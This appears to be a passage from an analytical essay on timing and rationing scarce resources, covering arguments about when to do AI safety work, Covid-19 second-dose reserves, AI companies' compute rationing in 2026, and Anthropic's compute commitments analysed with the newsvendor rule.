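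Ord's argument for working later is that people can't see distant dangers clearly. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that a different danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Work done closer to the danger can be targeted much better. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

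Other kinds of work lose value if they are late. It's better to change direction before a field has put decades into the wrong problem, and skills are worth more to someone who has longer to use them. Recruitment can compound, so Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages that each depend on the last, although Ord was less sure how many years of head start this justified. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on setting a direction, improving their skills and growing the field, and leave most research on specific risks until after that.

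This advice assumes that there is plenty of time and that the recruits will still be there when the work needs doing. For the timing, Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading researchers. One reader replied that movements sometimes disband, and that attracting researchers takes interesting research, because talking about doing research attracts people who like to talk about it. Ord allows for some of this, since he accepts early research that attracts talent or shows which risks are credible.

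Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for doing more of the specific work early. He compared safety work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years ("soon") with work that would help if it arrived in 20 to 70 years ("later"). The difficulty of each problem is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He argued that with this much uncertainty, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, so the value of one more year of work is inversely proportional to that total. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each extra year of work makes a larger difference.

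In his first model, the value of extra work on "soon" relative to "later" is the product of three ratios:

(*p*<sub>soon</sub> / *p*<sub>later</sub>) × (*n*<sub>soon</sub> / *n*<sub>later</sub>) × (*r*<sub>later</sub> / *r*<sub>soon</sub>)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work it will eventually receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of how the two cases compare from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median ratios were 0.22 for *p*, 1.5 for *n* and 10 for *r*, which multiply to 3.3. On these figures, work on the earlier, less likely case is about three times as valuable, mainly because the later case will get ten times as much work from other people.

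The first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that effort on both problems grows exponentially from what people have already done. A 1% increase today is then still a 1% increase whenever the danger arrives, so the shortage of time no longer favours "soon". The comparison depends on each problem's probability and how much work it has had so far. The median ratios were 0.22 and 3, which multiply to 0.66, so work on "later" is about one and a half times as valuable.

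Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and took them as weak support for more work on "soon". Calling the support weak seems right, because the estimates came from between five and eight people and varied enormously. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives about 150, so the result depends on whose estimates are used. It also depends heavily on the logarithm, as he acknowledges.

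A commenter on Ord's essay objected that people who do the easy work early leave only harder work for those who come later, so their contributions cancel out. The objection holds if the later people arrive before the danger does, but Cotton-Barratt was concerned with cases where they don't.

More than a decade later, Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gave more weight to hedging against an early arrival. His median date for AI that could transform the world was 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He argued against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until the events are upon us. The third condition for option value therefore fails, since nobody expects to learn the date in time to use it.

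Ord still defended some slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guessed that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stay with it about half the time, even after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives early.

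Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* objects that the usual case for focusing on an early arrival of advanced AI omits considerations on the other side, such as how good the future would be after an early or a late arrival if humanity avoided an AI takeover. It concludes that whether to focus on an early arrival depends on the problem someone is working on.

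Hiring and training testers is the kind of work that Ord wanted done early. A new tester can work on whatever model turns out to matter, whereas a test built around one model's quirks may be useless within a year. But a team that spends this month training people has less time to test the systems in its queue, some of which could be dangerous.

### Second doses in 2020 and 2021

The first Covid-19 vaccines were a public test of how to reserve and commit a scarce supply. Most required two doses, with a recommended gap of three weeks for Pfizer's vaccine and four for Moderna's. Giving a first dose therefore created a claim on a second one that might not have arrived yet.

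The US government first planned a very cautious reserve of COVID-19 vaccine. According to Stanford's *An Alternative Dose Distribution Of Tight COVID-19 Vaccine Supply*, it planned to withhold half of the supply from the states and release it three weeks later for second doses. No second dose would be late, but half of each delivery would sit in storage while the epidemic got worse.

*Alternative Dose Allocation Strategies to Increase Benefits From Constrained COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* (Tuite, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compared this fixed reserve with a flexible one over eight weeks. The flexible plan held back 10% of supply for the first three weeks, when hardly anyone was due a second dose, then 90% for three weeks and 50% after that. If supply stayed steady, the flexible plan averted 23–29% more cases and left 2.4 million more people with both doses. The study came out in early January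 2021. Later that month, according to Stanford, the health department announced that it would stop holding second doses in reserve.

A small reserve is safer when supply is steady, but real deliveries were erratic. In *Allocating COVID-19 Vaccines*, Shumsky, Smith and colleagues (2021) simulated a programme to vaccinate 1,000 people with an uncertain supply averaging 100 doses a week. The original US policy, which they called a lockbox, held back enough for the second doses due in the next four weeks. It delayed the average person's completed vaccination by more than a week compared with a reserve covering two weeks or less. They also penalised late second doses, counting each week late as equal to an extra week's delay in completing vaccination. With that penalty, the best reserve covered one and a half weeks of second doses when supply was very uncertain, and half a week when it was steadier.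 The lockbox was still too cautious when they tripled the penalty.

This is what Littlewood's rule would suggest. A reserve that never runs out is best only if the alternative use is worth nothing or a shortage is infinitely bad, and a first dose was worth a great deal. But keeping no reserve was also a mistake when supply was very uncertain, because about 45% of people got their second dose late and 5% waited at least four extra weeks. Even with no penalty for late second doses, a reserve of half a week finished the programme sooner than none. A first dose given just before a gap in deliveries didn't help anyone finish sooner, because the gap would delay the second dose.

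Shumsky and colleagues also showed that variation in supply makes doses late only when it is uncertain. A manager who knew every future delivery could give fewer first doses four weeks before a shortage, and nobody would have to wait for a second dose. A reliable delivery schedule can therefore replace part of a reserve, and so can pooling doses across sites. Deliveries to a hospital in New Hampshire varied two to three times as much, relative to their average, as deliveries to the whole state of Massachusetts, so a hospital managing its own doses would need a larger reserve for its size. In February 2021, the Biden administration assured the states that second doses would be available and asked them not to keep their own stocks.

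The UK went further and delayed second doses. In late 2020 its vaccine advisers recommended extending the gap between doses from three weeks to 12, so that for about three months most doses could be first doses. *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting* (Keeling, Moore and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the choice with round numbers. England could give two doses to 500,000 people aged over 90 and protect 80% of them (400,000 people), or give one dose to a million people aged over 87 and protect 50% (500,000 people).

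If everyone is at equal risk, giving one dose to more people is better than giving two doses to fewer whenever one dose gives more than half the protection of two. If the people first in line are at much higher risk, one dose has to give a larger share of that protection for spreading the doses to be better. *Comparison between 1 and 2 dose prioritisation* (2021) varied the protection from one dose and the number of doses available, and found that a strong first dose or a small supply favoured giving as many first doses as possible.

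A review team faces a similar choice between full reviews of a few systems and half-length reviews of twice as many. By the same arithmetic, half-length reviews are better if they catch more than half the faults that full ones would. The vaccine planners had trial evidence that one dose gave partial protection, but a review team would have to find its own figure, for example by recording how far into each full review testers found each fault.

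*Deviation from the recommended schedule* notes that countries lengthened the interval between doses without evidence on how a whole vaccination programme would perform with the longer interval. Early signs suggested that AstraZeneca's vaccine, the main one in the UK, worked better with a longer gap, but the UK applied the 12-week interval to every vaccine.

Later evidence supported the decision. Keeling and colleagues estimate that the longer interval prevented 32,000–72,000 hospital admissions and 4,000–9,000 deaths in England between December 2020 and September 2021. Their totals for each scenario imply that it prevented more admissions, about 68,000–96,000, a difference they don't explain. These figures come from a model of what would have happened with a three-week gap. The model assumes that the government would have lifted restrictions on the same dates and that people would have been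 no more cautious with more patients in hospital, so it probably overstates the benefit. It also assumes that the shorter gap would have protected people just as well against severe disease, which would tend to understate the benefit.

Part of the success was biological luck that the planners couldn't have counted on. *Importance of vaccine action and availability and epidemic severity* cites a finding that people over 80 had an antibody response 3.5 times as large when their second Pfizer dose came after 12 weeks instead of three. It also criticises early models that favoured delay for being too simple, including one that covered a short period and left out how the epidemic would develop.

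Delaying second doses also carried a risk. *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of vaccination models, describes a model that compared a gap of at least nine weeks between doses with the recommended schedule. In that model, the longer gap reduced deaths and hospital admissions, but delaying Pfizer's second dose could have increased infections if few people were already immune and the protection from one dose faded.

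The UK could respond to that kind of news because it could still change the date of the second dose, even though it couldn't take back the first. In May 2021, with hospital admissions rising and doubts about how well one dose worked against the new Delta variant, the government cut the interval between doses to eight weeks.

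## How AI companies rationed compute in 2026

Demand for compute grew much faster than supply in 2026, so AI companies had to decide who to serve first and what to hold back. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. Companies measure this traffic in tokens, the chunks of text that models process. Software built on OpenAI's models used 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March. Much of the growth came from AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own and use far more tokens than a chat.

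Supply couldn't grow that fast, because a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that the price of renting one of Nvidia's latest chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months that spring.

### Google's own researchers had to queue

Three parts of Google wanted TPUs, the AI chips the company designs. Researchers needed them for experiments and for training Gemini, Google's main AI model. The cloud business wanted to rent them to customers, and the search business wanted them too.

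The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* describes how the compute shortage affected Andrew Dai, who worked in Google's AI lab. In the summer of 2025, he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to work on the problem, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he wouldn't get enough compute at Google. He left and founded Elorian, which works on visual reasoning. Google's formal process may never have considered his idea. Managers who look only at the requests they receive will underestimate how much work a shortage prevents, because some people don't ask.

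Seniority didn't guarantee compute either. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who then co-led Gemini's development. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards, in June 2026. The timing suggests that the cut may have contributed to his departure.

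Google told the Los Angeles Times that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its top priorities, which include current customers and long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that leaders make sure its AI lab, Google DeepMind, has what it needs to build the best models. The newsletter Arpu reports that Pichai spends an hour a week reviewing how much compute each team uses.

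The most detailed description comes from Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the company's *Anat Ashkenazi Morgan Stanley Transcript 03 03 26* (2026). She said that Alphabet uses financial and operational measures to estimate the return on compute for search, cloud or Waymo, its self-driving car business. Those returns range from near and fairly certain to distant and experimental. She also said that about half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute in 2026, or slightly more, would go to the cloud business.

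This resembles ranking reviews by harm averted per day, with expected return in place of harm, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a cloud customer will pay $10 million for a block of chips, and a research project that needs them has a 2% chance of earning $1 billion. The project's expected return is $20 million, so it should go first. But if its true chance of success is below 1%, the customer should go first. Nobody can estimate a new idea's chances that precisely, whereas the customer's payment is written in a contract. An executive who has to defend the decision will probably find it easier to justify choosing the customer.

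Researchers have adapted to the rationing. Dai said people who want more compute often pick short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said some researchers at the top labs work on language models because that is where the compute and promotions are. Google offered researcher Anna Goldie more compute when she was about to leave. If companies give compute to people who threaten to resign, the allocation depends on those people's other job offers as well as the value of their projects.

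Hindustan Times reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* quotes him as saying that researchers need many chips to test new ideas "at a big enough scale". A small personal allowance may therefore not be enough to show whether an idea works.

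Before Google Brain merged with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind in 2023, it gave each researcher credits to spend on chips, at a price that rose and fell with demand. Researchers pooled their credits and used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google still keeps some compute for individual researchers, Dai said, but there is less of it when the company is training a large model. In 2024, one such training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

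Several of these critics now run their own companies, so they have reason to make leaving Google sound sensible. But Google acknowledges the shortage. Pichai told analysts on 29 April that the company was "compute constrained in the near term" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By August, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis had concluded in *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* that the cloud business had beaten Gemini in the competition for compute. This was their opinion, and Ashkenazi's figure can't confirm it, because a business can receive half of the chips and still have too few to meet customer demand.

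### How Sora, Claude and Copilot users lost access

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation tool, partly to move compute to coding and business products built on a new model codenamed Spud. The website and app were due to close on 26 April and the version for developers in September. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that she was spending much of her time looking for compute the company could use soon, and that it was having to choose which projects to shelve.

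Anthropic kept its products open but limited how much people could use them. It already had usage limits that reset every five hours, and it added weekly limits in August 2025. In March 2026, it began restricting use at busy times. Later that month, it changed its session limits and temporarily doubled the allowance during quieter hours.

These measures didn't keep the service reliable. The API that businesses use to run Claude in their own software worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder, which means it was down for almost 23 hours. At the 99.99% that established cloud providers usually achieve, it would have been down for about 13 minutes. Outages in April averaged around 30 minutes a day, twice the average over those 90 days. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, said he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's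 service kept failing.

An outage also rations compute, in the sense that some people get less than they asked for, but nobody chooses who they are. If a hospital and a student asking for help with an essay are both using the service when it fails, both lose access.

GitHub, a Microsoft company where programmers store and share code, announced new limits on its programming assistant, Copilot, on 10 April. It cited rapid growth, many people using the service at once and intensive use. People who reached a limit had to wait or switch to another model. Ten days later, GitHub stopped accepting new subscriptions.

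### What each method needs to know, and who loses

| Method | Example | What the company has to know | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by executives | Google | The likely value of each project | People with untested ideas or little influence |
| Quotas | Anthropic, GitHub | How much each person has used | Heavy users |
| Time-of-day limits | Anthropic | When demand is highest | People who can't change their hours |
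| Higher or metered prices | OpenAI's coding tool | What each task uses | People with little money |
| Closing a product | Sora | What each product uses and is worth | Everyone who relied on that product |
| Refusing new customers | GitHub | Who already subscribes | Anyone who arrives late |

Quotas require little information and can leave most customers unaffected. Suppose a company has 100 subscribers. Ninety-five of them want 10 hours of use a week and five want 100 hours each, for a total of 1,450 hours. If the company can supply only 1,200, a limit of 50 hours per person would reduce use to that amount without affecting the 95 lighter users. Anthropic likewise estimated that its weekly limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, according to SoylentNews' *Anthropic unveils new rate limits to curb Claude Code power users*.

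But a quota limits heavy users regardless of how valuable their work is. One of the five might be fixing security holes in hospital software while another leaves an agent running overnight for no particular reason, and both lose half their hours.

A weekly quota also does little about busy hours. Suppose a company can serve 40 people at a time, and 60 want to use the service in the morning but only 20 at night. The company could serve all 80 if 20 people moved from morning to night. A weekly limit might leave the morning just as crowded while cutting night-time use that displaces nobody. Anthropic's extra allowance at quiet hours was aimed at this problem and rewarded people who moved. The restrictions at busy times fell on people who couldn't move, such as those who have to work during office hours.

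Anthropic can also free compute for customers by pausing its own work. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Anthropic was using some of Amazon's chips for training in the evening and pausing that training during the day, when customers needed the chips. This keeps chips in reserve without leaving them idle, much as a review team can pause ordinary reviews when something urgent arrives. It works when a job can stop and restart with little loss. By contrast, Google's 2024 pause lasted months, and some of the research never resumed.

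Prices require the company to know less about its customers, because customers decide for themselves whether a task is worth paying for. In early April, OpenAI began charging businesses for its coding tool, Codex, by the token instead of a flat amount per message. A customer who sets an agent a task lasting several hours now pays more than one who asks a quick question. But willingness to pay depends on wealth, so a bank may pay for a trivial task while a charity gives up an important one. Google Brain's credits would have avoided much of this problem if researchers started with similar amounts, but they measured only how much each researcher wanted the chips, which may differ from what the work was worth to anyone else.

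AI companies were reluctant to raise prices much while they were competing for users, and by autumn some prices were falling. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports a fivefold price cut at OpenAI in July and a 20% cut for Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's leading models, in September. Yet by October, the price of renting an older Nvidia chip, the H100, on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. Model prices could fall while chip rents rose partly because more efficient models need less compute for each task.

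Closing a product frees more compute than a small change in quotas, but it treats all the product's users alike, so people who relied on Sora for a living lost it along with people who had tried it once. A closure is also harder to reverse than a quota, which a company can relax the next day. GitHub's halt on new subscriptions did not affect existing customers, which probably reduced complaints. But it gave compute to whoever had signed up first, and a sign-up date is a poor measure of how much someone needs the service.

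Ranking by executives is the only method in the table that could take everything into account, including a project's research value and dangers. Whether it does so depends on what the executives ask about and whom they believe.

### How Anthropic divided its compute

Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026, and its prospectus gave the public an unusually detailed look at its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* derives the following split from the prospectus. The outlet estimated the figures for free access and for training, research and internal use.

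| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% |

Anthropic's spending on compute rose by $6.62 billion between the two periods. Roughly 71% of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and about 21% went to serving paying customers. So in the six months when Anthropic restricted its customers at busy times, it spent at least twice as much on its own work as on serving them. The restrictions resulted partly from its choice of how much compute to leave for customers.

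These are shares of spending over half a year, so they don't show how the chips were divided at a particular time, such as a weekday morning. Customers probably had more than 27% of the chips on weekday mornings if Anthropic was still pausing training during the day. In October 2025, Albergotti reported that most of the million Amazon chips running Claude were being used to answer requests. This doesn't contradict the later figures, because it covers one group of chips in an earlier period, and some of the requests may have come from Anthropic's own staff.

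Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of compute but, as Tom's Hardware notes, hasn't said how it divides that pool. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that the company built a system to spread work across four families of chips, which should make it easier to move compute from one use to another. The prospectus doesn't specify who decides how much compute each kind of work should get.

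Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect training. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If the company had moved a lot of compute from training to customers in March, it might have had fewer outages that spring but less to sell by the autumn. This may explain how Anthropic split its compute, but the company hasn't said so.

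The breakdown also puts safety research in the same line as work that makes models more powerful, so it doesn't show how much of the $5.93 billion is for safety research.

### Whether danger affected these decisions

Security concerns influenced at least one of Anthropic's decisions about how to use compute. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company delayed training a powerful new model because of these concerns, even as it was trying to meet growing demand for Claude. Delaying a training run frees its chips for other work. Anthropic may still not routinely consider security when it divides compute between customers and research.

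NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. These decisions can affect compute indirectly, because an unreleased model needs no chips to serve customers. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. The measures might do so by using compute, or equally by taking up time or staff.

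In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company in its investor prospectus and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, danger may matter more to its decisions than the prospectus suggests.

Less is known about the other episodes. Google cited customers, users and long-term research as reasons for its choices, and Ashkenazi talked about expected returns. GitHub cited growth and heavy use. The Decoder describes compute as only part of OpenAI's reason for closing Sora, and the risks of realistic fake video may or may not have been another part. None of these companies said that danger played a part, but their explanations to customers, journalists and investors were brief, and they could have weighed danger without mentioning it.

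A company ranking uses of compute could also account for danger by counting the value of safety research, which needs chips too. If Google ranks that research along with everything else, its safety teams compete with paying cloud customers unless the company reserves a share of compute for them in advance, as OpenAI promised to do in 2023.

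## Buying compute years before the need is known

Companies order compute long before they know how many customers they will have, because a company that runs out can't get more within a month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a supercomputer normally takes three years to plan and another year to get working, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Leases SpaceXAI’s 220,000 NVIDIA GPU Colossus Cluster in Surprise Partnership*. Chips, electricity, land, transformers and cooling equipment are all scarce (Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*). Anthropic credits its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and it has already arranged for more to arrive between 2028 and 2031.

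Somebody has to pay for the buildings and chips before any customer uses them, and will want a guaranteed income in return. In one $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic (UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026)). Many of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay even for compute it doesn't use. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic told investors, as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

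A contract like this limits what the company can sensibly do later. Suppose it owes one supplier $10 billion a year whether or not it uses the chips, and rents $2 billion worth from another under a contract it can cancel. If it then needs $2 billion less compute, it will cancel the second contract even if those chips are better, because leaving the first supplier's chips idle saves nothing. Postponing a risky training run saves nothing either, so the company has to find another use for the chips or waste the money.

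### How Anthropic's commitments grew

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had committed to buying at least $55 billion or so from its suppliers, not counting equipment leases. By the end of June 2026, the figure was about $265.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company then signed about $245 billion more, including leases. During the shortage that spring, Anthropic was restricting its customers at busy times.

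Anthropic's quickest source of extra compute was SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It immediately doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool and stopped lowering them at busy times for individual subscribers. The compute was available this quickly because SpaceX had already built the data centre to train its own model, Grok, and the mix of chips didn't suit that work.

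Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, or nearly $45 billion over three years, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and that if compute became very tight "we might need it back at some point" (NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026)).

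An exit clause is worth less to Anthropic if SpaceX can use it too. Anthropic would want to leave when compute is plentiful, but SpaceX would want to leave when compute is scarce and Anthropic needs it most. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could use the clause to force the rent up. Musk replied that the clause could also work against SpaceX, since it will earn less if compute becomes cheap (金融界, *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议*, 2026, in Chinese).

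By October the two companies had enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the companies' filings and finds that they had also postponed the earliest date either side could give notice to end the agreements, to January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other.

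Anthropic's own customers have promised it much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would shift some of the risk to them.

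This mismatch matters more if growth slows. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026, $11.6 billion over the next three months and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which Understanding AI (2026) calls incredible growth by normal standards but slower than before. The third-quarter figure equals about $67 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered.

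### Why the published totals range from $518 billion to $901 billion

News outlets have published very different totals for these commitments, mainly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and the outlets counted different things. In September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The public version of 26 October left the total blank, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes, so journalists added up the deals themselves. MarketWatch, The New York Times and Tom's Hardware all arrived at a maximum of $807 billion. Comparing the figures supplier by supplier explains most of the difference.

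| Supplier | September draft ($ billion) | October prospectus ($ billion) | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | 161.2 | No |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | No |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | No |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | No |
| SpaceX | 84.5 | 120.5 | Yes, from early 2027 |
| AMD | 20 | 20 | No, but no fixed amount |
| Nscale | – | 44.6 | In limited cases |
| Lambda | – | 41.3 | In part |
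| Google and others, 2028–2031 | – | 125–150 | Not stated |
| Total | 518 | 782–807 | |

"No" in the table means that Anthropic can leave the contract only if something goes badly wrong, such as a default or a serious breach by the supplier. The first four suppliers account for about 80% of the September total, which matches the share that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. In October, those four came to about $431 billion. Yeni Şafak reports a similar figure, $417 billion, for what Anthropic owes regardless of business conditions.

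Both of the highest totals come from an updated prospectus. UA.News gives $895.4 billion for data centres through 2045. Mint (2026) gives $900.9 billion for purchases and leases that are "mostly" for computing, so the extra $5.5 billion may be for something else. Mint's total excludes a further $150–175 billion whose dollar amounts aren't fixed. Without a similar $125–150 billion, the October figure is $657 billion, so the comparable increase was about $240 billion. Some of that increase may come from older deals, because the October version mentioned deals that it didn't describe.

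The $431 billion is the best guide to how much of the October total Anthropic was committed to paying even if demand collapsed. The $901 billion is closer to what it will spend if it keeps growing, and about half of that is due by the end of 2030.

### How much compute to buy

The newsvendor rule is named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Buyers use it to weigh the cost of buying too little against the cost of buying too much.

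Let *S* be the cost of shortage, meaning the profit a company loses for each dollar of compute it needs but doesn't have. Let *E* be the cost of surplus, meaning what it loses on each dollar of compute it has but doesn't need. Let *F* be the chance that the amount bought so far will meet demand. One more dollar of compute gains *S* if that amount turns out to be too little, and loses *E* if it turns out to be enough. The expected gain is (1 − *F*) × *S* and the expected loss is *F* × *E*. The company should keep buying until they are equal, which happens when

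*F* = *S* / (*S* + *E*)

Suppose each dollar of compute brings in $2 if used and nothing if idle. The company then loses $1 of profit for each dollar of compute it lacks and $1 for each dollar left idle, so it should buy until it has a 50% chance of having enough. If it can resell idle compute for 70 cents on the dollar, *E*, the loss per idle dollar, falls to $0.30, and it should buy until that chance is 1/(1 + 0.3), or 77%.

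To turn these percentages into purchases, suppose the company is equally likely to need any amount from $40 billion to $160 billion.

| A used dollar earns | An idle dollar recovers | Chance of having enough | Amount to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | nothing | 50% | $100 billion |
| $2.00 | $0.70 | 77% | $132 billion |
| $1.50 | nothing | 33% | $80 billion |
| $1.50 | $0.70 | 63% | $115 billion |

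Littlewood's rule for reserves uses the same calculation. For the review team, *E* was 0.54 units a day and *S* was 1.46, which gives a 73% chance of having enough.

The company can commit to less compute in advance if it can rent more at short notice. If a unit costs $1 in advance and $1.40 at short notice, the company loses only $0.40 on each unit it is short. If unused compute also has no resale value, the company should buy in advance until it has a 29% chance of having enough. Anthropic buys compute at short notice when demand exceeds its capacity, and Tom's Hardware reports that this compute typically costs more per unit. But a company can't count on finding any in a general shortage.

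An AI company can't count on a good resale price either, because it is most likely to have idle chips when demand for AI has fallen short across the industry and its rivals are selling too. The rule should use the resale price in that situation, which may be far below 70 cents. The type of chip matters too. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs, the Google chips behind Anthropic's Broadcom leases, are harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

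Broadcom has agreed to protect the lenders in the $63 billion deal if Anthropic fails to meet its lease obligations. If the equipment then sells for less than 72.5% of what is still owed on it, Broadcom will make up the difference. Anthropic can't use this guarantee to get rid of chips it no longer wants.

The rule also treats every lost dollar alike, although a large enough compute surplus could leave a company unable to pay its bills. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its Broadcom lease payments with notes that convert into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% if the company misses certain revenue targets. A dollar of idle compute could therefore cost a company already struggling to pay its bills more than a dollar. If it costs $1.30, the 50% in the first example falls to 43%.

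### Why average revenue is a poor guide

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, up from $0.40 at the start of 2025. The ratio rose partly because demand surged while Anthropic's supply of compute was largely fixed in advance, which left the company with too little. The ratio is therefore not a reliable value for the return on a used dollar in the rule, since it doesn't show what the company would earn in 2028 after buying several times as much compute.

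The average also divides all revenue by all compute, including the compute used for research. Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. When customers are waiting, another dollar spent on serving them might earn much more than $2.08. When no customers are waiting, the extra dollar earns nothing unless the company cuts its prices or uses the chips for research.

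A company can lose money on new compute while its average return still looks healthy. Suppose it earns $20 billion from $10 billion of compute, then spends another $5 billion and earns only $3 billion more. It still earns an average of $1.53 for each dollar spent on compute, but it has lost $2 billion on the new purchase.

### Reports of surplus chips in late 2026

In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX was cutting the prices it charged to rent out chips. According to the figures Parekh (2026) relays in the newsletter *AI*, the hourly price of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip had fallen from $15–15.50 to $10–12 for customers renting small clusters. Parekh also wrote that Anthropic had returned about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX was offering to new customers for about $5 an hour when the market rate was $6.53.

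*降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026), IT之家's Chinese-language report on the same research, attributes a weaker claim to SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic might not renew its contract for the H200s. It also says Anthropic executives had told analysts that the SpaceX deal would not run beyond the second quarter of 2027. Musk disputed this, saying that Anthropic would very probably stay and wanted another 10 gigawatts. Both companies had reasons to say these things, since Anthropic might get a lower price by appearing ready to leave, and SpaceX had to reassure investors about a customer that supplied almost a third of its revenue.

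The two companies' filings confirm the exit clause, but they don't show that Anthropic has used it. By Cape Fear Advisors' reading, Anthropic couldn't leave either agreement before about April 2027. SpaceX was reportedly offering the H200s for early 2027, so those chips may be covered by a separate lease, or the companies may have agreed to release them sooner.

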